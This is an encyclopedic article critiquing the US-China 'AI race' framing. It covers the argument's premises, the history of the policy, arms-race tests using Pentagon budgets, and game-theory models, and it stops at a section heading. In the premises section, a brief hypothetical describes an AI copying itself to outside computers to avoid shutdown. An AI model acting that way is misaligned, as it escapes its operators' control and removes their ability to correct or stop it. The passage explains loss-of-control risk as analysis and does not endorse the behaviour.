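# Critiques of the "AI race" framing

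## What the claim of an AI race says and where it came from

The "AI race" is the idea that developers of artificial intelligence are in a contest that the fastest will win. The contestants may be companies, but most people who use the phrase now mean the United States and China. The idea is also official US policy. The first sentence of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, places America "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Scholars and journalists have objected to the idea since 2018, some because they think it is inaccurate and others because they think it is dangerous.

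Race framing means describing AI development as a contest of this sort. A speaker can intend it as a description (the two countries are racing now), a forecast (they will race once AI becomes powerful enough) or a call to act (we should hurry). Evidence against one of these may not count against the others. For example, proof that the Chinese government spends little on the most advanced systems today would undermine the description but not the forecast.

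### The argument in five premises

Politicians rarely lay out the reasoning behind the phrase. Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. There are rivals, and they are trying to win.
2. They are competing for the same thing.
3. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting prize.
4. What one side gains, the other side loses.
5. Speed should therefore govern policy.

The premise about rivals concerns their intentions. Two countries that both spend heavily on AI are racing only if they are trying to beat each other, and each may have its own reasons for spending. Many writers go further and speak of an arms race, in which two or more rivals build up military strength abnormally fast in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. An arms race can start without either side wanting to dominate. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety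 make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. For example, if a country builds missile defences, its neighbour may suspect that it wants to be able to strike without fear of retaliation, and build more missiles.

Rivals must also want the same thing to be in one race. In the most dramatic version of the claim, they want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. An example would be a single system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a lawyer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all fields. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

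Governments may want diffusion rather than AGI, though. Diffusion is the adoption of a technology throughout an economy or an army, as distinct from its invention. Inventors had working electric motors decades before most factories ran on them. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has its effects by spreading through many sectors. A country pursuing AGI and a country pursuing diffusion may both be working very hard, but toward different goals.

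Unless the prize lasts, coming first is worth only the few months until the rival catches up. The largest proposed prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry an AI could provide this advantage by locating and destroying an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, eliminating its nuclear deterrent. Smaller possible prizes include the power to set technical standards and a large share of the world market.

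A situation is zero-sum when one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither can benefit from an agreement. Much of what people hope to get from AI does not seem zero-sum. For example, a cancer drug that a laboratory in Boston finds with AI's help would also treat patients in Shanghai. Military superiority seems closer to zero-sum. How far the zero-sum premise holds therefore depends a good deal on which goal the speaker has in mind.

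A government that puts speed first can go faster itself, for instance by cutting regulation, or it can slow its rival down. The main tool for slowing a rival is export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment, chiefly to China. The Biden administration imposed a sweeping set in October 2022. The need for speed is an inference from the other four premises, though officials often treat it as a starting point. It also depends on an extra assumption, that hurrying does less harm than coming second. The harm critics fear most is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and can no longer be stopped. For example, a system might copy itself to outside computers when its operators try to shut it down, and nobody could then remove it.

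The strongest version of the argument does not require certainty about any of this. If a government believes there is even a one-in-ten chance that the first country with superintelligence could permanently dominate all the others, it has a reason to hurry. It also has a reason to distrust a rival's promise to go slowly, since it might never be able to correct a mistake.

A critic may reject one premise while accepting others. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the strongest form of the premise about the prize, that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage. But they deny that China appears bent on racing for it yet, and they think a US dash for AGI would endanger everyone, including Americans. An economist might instead accept that the two countries are trying to beat each other, but say the contest is not zero-sum because each benefits from the other's inventions.

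Defenders of racing can also drop the premise that AGI is near. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race claim, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismisses the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, still described a race, but he said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so arguing that nobody is close to AGI doesn't refute his version.

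The objections also differ in kind. Some critics hold that the claim is false. They say, for instance, that the Chinese government is not trying to build AGI first, which budget figures or leaked plans could disprove. Others think the concepts are confused. If nobody can state what would count as winning at AI, then "America is ahead" has no clear meaning, and defenders of the claim need a better definition, not more data. Still others think that acting on the claim is wrong even if the race is real, because haste is too dangerous or because no government has the right to impose such a risk on the rest of the world.

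### How the claim developed

The American debate goes back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), published twelve days later, the State Council describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and lists "to build China's first-mover advantage" among the plan's purposes. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion.

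The plan also has long passages on factories, courts, traffic and care for the elderly, and a section on the transfer of AI between civilian and military users, including its use in command and decision-making. The State Council conceded that China lagged behind the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It promised to take an active part in the global governance of AI and wanted the technology's development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The State Council itself stated the premises about rivals and about being first, but alongside an industrial policy that would make sense without a rival. In a companion essay, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), the translators called the plan an ambitious roadmap and put "lead" in quotation marks.

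American readers in defence and technology noticed at once. According to Transformer, a sponsored magazine article by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Company executives soon warned against regulation on the same grounds. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology firms to work with the military. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though fear of China is unlikely to explain all of that rise, since interest in AI was growing everywhere in those years.

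Criticism started almost as early. By November 2017, less than four months after the Chinese plan came out, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The paper shared a best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics. Later in 2018, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding questioned the zero-sum premise, and in 2019 Heather Roff questioned whether "arms race" was the right term.

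None of this held back the claim in Washington. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," its members wrote. According to Transformer, they wanted:

- more federal money for AI research;
- a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI;
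- closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial AI companies;
- tighter export controls on equipment for making chips.

The export controls of October 2022 followed. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and winning the AI race began to look more valuable. Transformer describes three ideas that then became popular in US policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would hold a decisive strategic advantage.

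The best-known official statement of that view came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report every year on the security side of trade with China. The commissioners' letter to Congress in USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) is dated 19 November 2024. Their first recommendation, in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that puts government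 orders ahead of a supplier's other orders.

The commissioners' definition of AGI was unusually demanding. It required systems to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what other writers call superintelligence. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their judgement that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and saw "a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China". In their 2025 report, the commissioners extended the reasoning to quantum computing, writing that whoever led in it and in AI would "control the encryption of the digital economy" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025).

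By then the Trump administration had made the race part of its own strategy, though with a different goal. "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" was published on 23 July 2025. According to its opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan then compares the AI race to the space race. It groups more than 90 policy actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The opening lines name no opponent, but Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised the policy as one of supremacy in the race with China. In a statement reported in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*, Trump called it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned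 and unchallenged global technological dominance".

In a July 2026 interview, Trump said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the AI industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. A reporter asked Trump about this the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He answered that the United States was leading China, and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he also thought winning would itself help deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was milder but still wanted any "guardrails" to preserve the country's edge over China.

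In other remarks to journalists, Trump treated the AI race and the arms race as one. According to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире*, he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and said that whoever won the race for superintelligence would be victorious.

Trump softened his position on safety rules a little in November 2026, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, so long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports. His argument for racing stayed the same, and the interview included most of its five premises. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him as saying of AI, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." He also put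 China about a year behind, treated the two countries as the only real competitors and promised the winner enormous power, according to Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026).

On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen chaired by President Xi Jinping, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with a July speech in which Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Xi was publicly rejecting the description of AI development as a race. His speech is weaker evidence of what his government is doing, since a country that is behind has its own reasons to recommend sharing.

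Congress has meanwhile kept its attention on China. The USCC published its next annual report on 18 November, with 30 recommendations and a prominent focus on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). In the same month the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The chairmen compare these models to the cheap Huawei equipment that small American carriers bought despite official warnings and that later cost billions of dollars to remove. The investigators found Chinese models already in wide use across the American economy and attributed their free distribution to a deliberate Chinese strategy of making other countries dependent. The contest they describe is over whose models other countries depend on, not over AGI, and the first group of remedies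 they propose is to "build the American alternative".

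## Whether the competition is an arms race

Politicians often treat "AI race" and "arms race" as the same thing, as Trump did in his remarks about the microchip. Scholars of war use "arms race" more narrowly. They look at how fast countries increase their military spending and why. Anyone with the budget figures can therefore check, at least roughly, whether AI has set off an arms race.

### What counts as an arms race

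One of the main sceptics is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, took his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. On Wallace's definition, two or more countries are in an arms race if:

- their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time;
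- the growth comes from the military competition between them and not from domestic causes;
- their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other;
- their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace also quantified "abnormally fast". Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. A budget doubles in about 16 years at the normal rate, seven years at 10 percent, and three years at 25 percent.

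As Scharre points out, much of the literature on arms races requires a rapid rise in spending or forces above the usual level. By that standard, a country that buys new technology and modernises its forces is not automatically in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind. Other scholars put the threshold elsewhere, and some don't set one.

### Why Scharre and Roff rejected the term

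Scharre first argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and that most of its uses have nothing to do with war. He thinks even the most important advantages between countries may come from civilian uses, through higher productivity and economic growth.

Heather Roff wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". According to later papers that cite her, she wanted people to discuss AI as a component of other systems, or "AI +". For example, AI can improve a radar or speed up a payroll office, but adding those two improvements together would not show which country is ahead.

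Pascal and Hwang (2019) similarly argued in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* that it is unclear what it would mean for a country to win at machine learning, because it is a collection of methods with uses as varied as recognising objects in pictures and composing symphonies. They expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to drones and other military systems for the foreseeable future, though they still thought it worth paying to stay ahead in those systems. The comparison with electricity remains popular. A July 2026 article from Cambridge's Bennett School groups AI with electricity and telecommunications and asks why the arms race metaphor persists.

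All this seems right about AI in general, but it can't settle the question for military AI. HMS *Dreadnought*, which gave its name to the battleships of the Anglo-German naval race, ran on steam turbines, as did power stations and ocean liners. Nobody speaks of a steam turbine race, but turbines were part of an arms race. Roff's "AI +" allows for the same possibility, since if two countries are racing to build drones that depend on AI, then AI is part of an arms race.

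Scharre accepts that armed forces around the world are working to adopt AI, and that the United States and China arguably have the comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies that Wallace's definition requires. But he argues that spending on military AI does not support calling the competition an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. The estimate is crude, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships. Private companies spend much more, but mostly on things other than weapons, so including their spending would raise the total but make "arms" a less accurate description.

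Scharre still thinks the two countries are in a security dilemma, which can leave both worse off. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more, while neither side gained much. With AI, he worries most about speed. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its opponents may feel they have to do the same, until nobody can control the fighting. He is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", borrowing the term from biologists, who use it for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. He also thinks the mere belief in a race could lead armies to field AI they have not properly tested.

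Whether there is an arms race is a separate question from whether a country should build more weapons. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that building up forces can be rational for a state even when its rival will respond. Glaser calls a build-up that poorly suits the state's security environment "suboptimal arming". Haydn Belfield and a co-author borrow the term in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, where they warn that fears about a rival's weapons, especially nuclear ones, have proved overblown before.

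### Other names for the competition

In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still said the competition was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, because AI took only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and was "not even a priority." He called the contest an "adoption competition" instead.

He reasoned that both armed forces will have access to roughly the same technology. Even if the leading American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, that lead "means nothing" if the US military is five or ten years behind those laboratories in using what they make. The important thing is to learn what to do with the technology, as armies once had to learn what to do with tanks.

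The argument depends on the military remaining slow to adopt AI, and the Pentagon has since tried to speed up. It now offers current commercial models to its whole workforce through its GenAI.mil platform. This gets the technology to the military sooner, but it doesn't show that commanders have changed how they fight, which Scharre thinks is the hard part.

Carlo Diehl and Daniel Lambach argued in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (2022) that the rivalry over AI was obvious but was not a classic arms race. In 2025, Stefka Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Christian Reuter proposed calling it a "geopolitical innovation race" instead.

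The four researchers analysed 34 strategy papers from the United States, China and the European Union for the 2025 article. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter's German summary of the work, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, cites several of them. The American papers include the final report of the National Security Commission on AI and a Pentagon strategy for AI education. The Chinese papers include the State Council's 2017 plan and a notice from the education ministry to universities. The European papers include the European Commission's 2018 communication on AI and a report on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

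The researchers compared how the papers describe what each side stands to gain, who takes part, what they want, and what AI is. In a pure arms race, states would act as single units and care only about security, and AI would be a weapon. The papers fit this picture poorly. All three governments present themselves as steering networks of ministries, companies and universities. They want growth and prestige as well as security, and they waver between expecting a rival's loss and expecting gains for everyone. The papers mention weapons (one Chinese paper refers to "killer bees"), but they more often describe AI as a key technology for the whole economy.

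The researchers thought "innovation race", a term economists already use, was too narrowly economic to cover the struggle between states, so they did not adopt it unchanged. PEASEC, the Darmstadt research group to which Schmid and Reuter belong, describes the result on its web page *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* as a middle ground, where governments have opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely use them.

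This is good evidence that governments want many things from AI, but weaker evidence about armies. Several of the papers come from civilian bodies, which one would expect to write about growth and education. The government papers that the German summary cites date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the American export controls. The researchers note that the American state and industry have grown closer since 2025. Their new name for the competition still contains the word "race", though they warn that talk of a race encourages governments to treat innovation as a contest between states.

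### Why the growth test and the share test disagree

Budgets show more directly what armed forces are doing, though the result depends on how one reads them. The Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. Even after inflation, the growth rate was far above Wallace's 10 percent threshold, so by the growth test this looks like an arms race.

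The share test gives the opposite result. AI made up about 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's 2024 budget of more than $800 billion.

The two tests disagree because they measure different things. Wallace was writing about growth in a country's total military spending, and spending on a new technology can grow very quickly without much effect on the total. If AI makes up 0.2 percent of a budget and AI spending grows by 31 percent, that adds only about 0.06 percent to the whole budget. Nearly every new technology passes the growth test in its first years because spending on it starts close to zero, so growth in AI spending is poor evidence of an arms race on its own.

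The share test also has problems, one of which is that nobody agrees on what to count. Bloomberg Government found $5 billion of AI research in fiscal 2020, while the Pentagon's own AI request for the following year was about $800 million. The two figures probably cover different things, since AI programmes can hardly have shrunk by five-sixths in a year.

A small share of military spending also doesn't rule out an arms race in one kind of weapon. The US defense budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $71.4 billion for nuclear forces, about 5 percent of the total, and few people would say that is too little for a nuclear arms race. So the most useful question is whether spending on military AI has become large enough to push up total defense spending.

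### The 2027 budget request

The newest American figures are much larger than those Scharre used. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, requests $1.45 trillion in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), up from the $861.9 billion it received in 2025 and $1,009.1 billion in 2026. That would be an increase of 44 percent in one year, or about 30 percent a year over two years. Even after inflation, growth in the total budget would easily pass Wallace's test.

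The request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that link the commanders of different services, and another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. Officials had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The $58.5 billion is more than the $52.9 billion requested for critical munitions, which the department calls one of its top priorities. If Congress provides the money, Scharre's remark that AI is "not even a priority" will no longer be true.

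That is far from certain, because much of the money is outside the regular budget. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $350 billion that Congress would have to provide through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate pass budget measures. This includes $46.0 billion for AI data centres and $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance programme. Of the Drone Dominance money, $39.2 billion counts toward autonomous systems and the rest toward defences against drones. The table shows the request with and without the reconciliation money.

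| Fiscal year 2027 | Whole request | Regular budget only |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $1,450 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Growth on the previous year | 44% | 28% |
| AI and joint command networks | $58.5 billion (4.0% of total) | at most $12.5 billion (1.1%) |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion (3.7%) | $14.8 billion (1.3%) |

AI and autonomy would together take almost 8 percent of the budget with the extra money and about 2.5 percent without it. Without it, AI alone would take close to the 1 percent that Scharre mentioned in 2025, and the request for autonomous systems would be only about a tenth larger than the previous year's.

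Most of the proposed budget for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group depends on reconciliation. The office took over a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for use in the Pacific. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), which calls the prospects for future reconciliation bills "dim" because the Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November. In a September report on weapons spending, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the extra money for drones and AI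 as a Pentagon request.

The full $46.0 billion request may overstate annual spending, because officials describe both the data centres and the drone programme as multi-year investments. Spread over five years, for example, it would come to $9.2 billion a year.

Drone spending also covers much more than AI. Of the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, $16.9 billion is for buying drones and other unmanned vehicles, $13.5 billion for keeping them supplied in a war, $4.3 billion for training and staffing, and $14.4 billion for defending against drones. The remaining $4.5 billion is for the software and testing that would let the machines work together. Scharre told Rodriguez that people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control.

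Still, the increases for AI and autonomy alone could bring the whole request close to Wallace's threshold for a year, which is a stricter test than the ones above. Suppose that all of the $58.5 billion for AI were new and that spending on autonomous systems grew from $13.4 billion to $54.0 billion. Both assumptions favour those who see an arms race, since the Pentagon already spends something on AI. Together the increases would come to about $99 billion, which is less than a quarter of the total rise but almost 10 percent of the 2026 budget. The same calculation for the regular budget alone gives less than 2 percent.

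### Whether the build-up is mutual

An arms race needs at least two countries. The Chinese government announced a 7.2 percent increase in its defence budget in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is faster than Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Many foreign analysts think China spends more on its armed forces than it admits, and Beijing publishes no figure for military AI, so nobody outside the government can run the share test for China with much confidence. Its army is clearly interested in the technology. In an essay for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, Peter Quaranto mentions four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, which China showed at an exercise in 2025. But we can't judge from one exercise how quickly spending is rising.

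Wallace also requires that the countries be reacting to each other. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and to make the armed forces "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". Officials then wrote in the Department of War budget that they were reorganising their AI projects "to win the AI arms race". They may be using the term loosely, but if the people who set the budget believe they are in an arms race, rivalry is probably one of the causes of the increase.

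The spending also has other causes. When officials presented the drone request, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that the war in Ukraine had shown why the weapons were necessary. The budget lists deterring China as one of four priorities, alongside defending American territory, making allies pay more and rebuilding the defence industry. The extra $350 billion would also pay for mining critical minerals and repairing barracks, which partly reflect the domestic causes that Wallace wanted to exclude.

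Part of the new strategy also fits Scharre's "adoption competition" rather well. The request includes $500 million for the strategy's "pace-setting projects", which are meant to show how quickly the department can put AI to use. Officials want to automate work in intelligence reporting, cyber operations, manufacturing and maintenance. Only some of this involves weapons. Even the $46.0 billion "AI Arsenal" consists mainly of computing infrastructure, which the intelligence agencies would also use.

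Other countries are spending more too. A research paper from the London think tank Chatham House (2026) links the growth of defence-driven innovation to a worsening security order and a fear of relying on others for important technology. This growth makes the field more military than it was in 2021, but it doesn't fit a model of two rivals reacting to each other, because a government that pays for its own AI after losing trust in its American supplier isn't trying to match an enemy's weapons.

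*The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, 2025), a collection of academic essays, rejects the idea of a single "AI arms race" and describes several overlapping rivalries, in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare, that AI makes more intense. Roff's "AI +" similarly treats AI as a component, but she used the idea to argue that the term "AI arms race" misleads, while the collection uses it to explain how AI can feed arms races in several kinds of weapons at once. This version of the arms race claim is stronger because it still holds if AI is a general-purpose technology. But it has to be tested separately for each kind of weapon, because a rivalry in drones would not show that there is one in nuclear command systems.

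Scharre concluded that "there is no AI arms race". That still holds for AI as a whole, since most AI is not military. For military AI, his conclusion was well supported in 2021 but is less secure now, because it depended on AI being a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget, and the Pentagon has asked to change that. If Congress provides only the regular budget, AI will remain at around 1 percent of it, and his argument will be about as strong as before. If Congress funds the full request, the United States will build up military AI and drones at a speed typical of arms races. Even then, calling it an arms race in Wallace's sense would require evidence that China was doing the same in response.

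## Whether one country's gain is the other's loss

Even a genuine arms race does not have to be zero-sum. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades building nuclear weapons against each other, yet they signed treaties limiting those weapons because each expected to be better off. The United States and China could both gain from agreeing to develop AI more carefully if their contest over AI is similar, but they would have nothing to agree on if it is zero-sum.

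### An early case against zero-sum thinking

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that China would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and deploying AI. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed the book for *Foreign Affairs* in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*. They thought Lee had exaggerated China's advantage and warned that such exaggeration could worsen an "increasingly zero-sum conversation", even though Lee himself wanted both countries to share the benefits of AI.

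Lee's forecast depended on two claims. He thought researchers had already done much of the difficult work, so success would now go to entrepreneurs who could turn algorithms into businesses, and China had plenty of such entrepreneurs. He also thought data had become more important than brilliant scientists, and he called China the "Saudi Arabia of data".

Zwetsloot and colleagues replied that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, had improved through a series of small and medium-sized innovations, and that these were continuing. They also doubted that data is like oil. Unlike oil, which will run almost any engine, a data set mostly helps answer questions about the things it records. For example, a Chinese company may be very good at predicting which news stories Chinese readers want, but it is far from clear that this would help the Chinese army.

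The United States still seems to lead China in AI research, although Eric Schmidt predicted in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and overtake it by 2025. According to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026), the United States produces more notable AI models than China, by 40 to 15, and controls 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. But a count of models doesn't measure how good they are, and Trump puts China only about a year behind.

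Who is ahead has little to do with whether a contest is zero-sum. A chess player who is losing badly is still playing a zero-sum game. The review's more important point is that both sides could lose. Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote that if governments went back to a "Cold War mindset", they might rush accident-prone weapons into service or inadvertently spread dangerous technology, which would probably harm national security. They still wanted the United States to compete by funding basic research and acting against illicit transfers of technology.

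### Which ties between the two AI sectors survive

Another common objection is that the two countries' AI sectors depend on each other. Justin Sherman, then a cybersecurity policy fellow at the think tank New America, argued this in *Don’t Call It an ‘Arms Race’* (Nextgov, 2019). Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms. American companies relied heavily on Chinese manufacturing, which would become more important as they put AI into robots and drones. Researchers in the two countries wrote papers together, and the Chinese search company Baidu belonged to a US-based AI safety consortium. Sherman acknowledged the security risks, including the theft of American intellectual property, but he thought broad restrictions might hurt American universities and businesses by cutting off money and knowledge.

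Some of these ties have since weakened. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, points out that successive American administrations have restricted investment as well as exports. In August 2023, for instance, President Biden banned certain American technology investments in China.

The United States restricted its chip trade with China and then partly reopened it. After the first export controls of 2022, American officials restricted more types of chips and chip-making tools, as well as Chinese companies across the semiconductor supply chain, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. But in December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China if the US government received a 25 percent fee on all sales, according to *Countries must move beyond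 seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026).

The United States in turn depends on China for rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets in 2025. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, finds bottlenecks and near-monopolies at every layer of the AI supply chain. Späth thinks no country outside the United States and China could realistically secure independent access to every layer.

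Open-weight models have become a stronger tie between the two countries since Sherman wrote. OpenAI shuts out Chinese users, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release open-weight models, and the House Homeland Security Committee found such models in use throughout the American economy. According to Späth, open models have consistently caught up with the best closed ones within months. When an American start-up builds its product on a free Chinese model, it benefits from Chinese research, and the Chinese developer gains influence.

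Any decline in research cooperation is harder to measure. Sherman gave examples of cooperation but didn't count joint papers or researchers who moved between the countries, so his article provides no baseline.

The two sectors still depend on each other for hardware and increasingly for models, although governments have made investment harder. Both sides therefore lose something when they cut ties. Their rivalry may still be harmful, because countries can trade and prepare for war at the same time. Britain and Germany were important trading partners while they were racing to build battleships.

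Dependence also gives governments leverage over each other. The United States can threaten China's AI industry because American companies dominate the market for AI chips, and China can threaten American manufacturers because it processes much of the world's rare earths. A defender of racing could reasonably see this dependence as a reason to become self-sufficient quickly.

Whether the contest is zero-sum depends on what each side gets from each possible outcome. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article on the website of the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a widespread feeling in Washington and Beijing that technology competition is becoming zero-sum, but finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

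### Three versions of the contest

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The simplest games have two players with two options each. Suppose the United States and China must each choose between care and speed in developing AI, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives three versions of this game. When only one side races, its result is listed first. The numbers are illustrative.

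| | Zero-sum game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| One races alone | 1, −1 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the zero-sum game, racing is always the better choice. A country whose rival is careful gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. If the rival races, the country gets 0 by racing and −1 by being careful. Both countries therefore race and get 0 each. They would also get 0 each if they were both careful, so an agreement to be careful would gain neither country anything.

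The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, they are worse off than if both had kept quiet. Similarly, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is careful and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. But if both race, each gets only 1, while an agreement to be careful would give each 3. Each would then be tempted to cheat and get 4, so the agreement would need inspections or penalties.

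The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The best choice depends on what the other side does. If its rival is careful, a country gets 4 by being careful and 3 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and nothing by being careful. An agreement to be careful would give both sides twice what they get when both race, and neither would want to cheat as long as it trusted the other.

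If a government believes its rival will be careful with probability q, care is worth 4q on average, and speed is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Care is better when 4q is greater than 2 + q, so q must be above 2/3. A government that puts q at only 60 percent should therefore race, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

The 2/3 threshold depends on the payoffs in the table. If a careful country that gets left behind received 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/2. If it received −6, for example because its rival could then dominate it, the threshold would rise to 8/9. People who fear a rival's decisive strategic advantage can therefore accept that the contest is a stag hunt and still reasonably want to race, because they think being left behind would be terrible.

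### How the danger of haste changes the game

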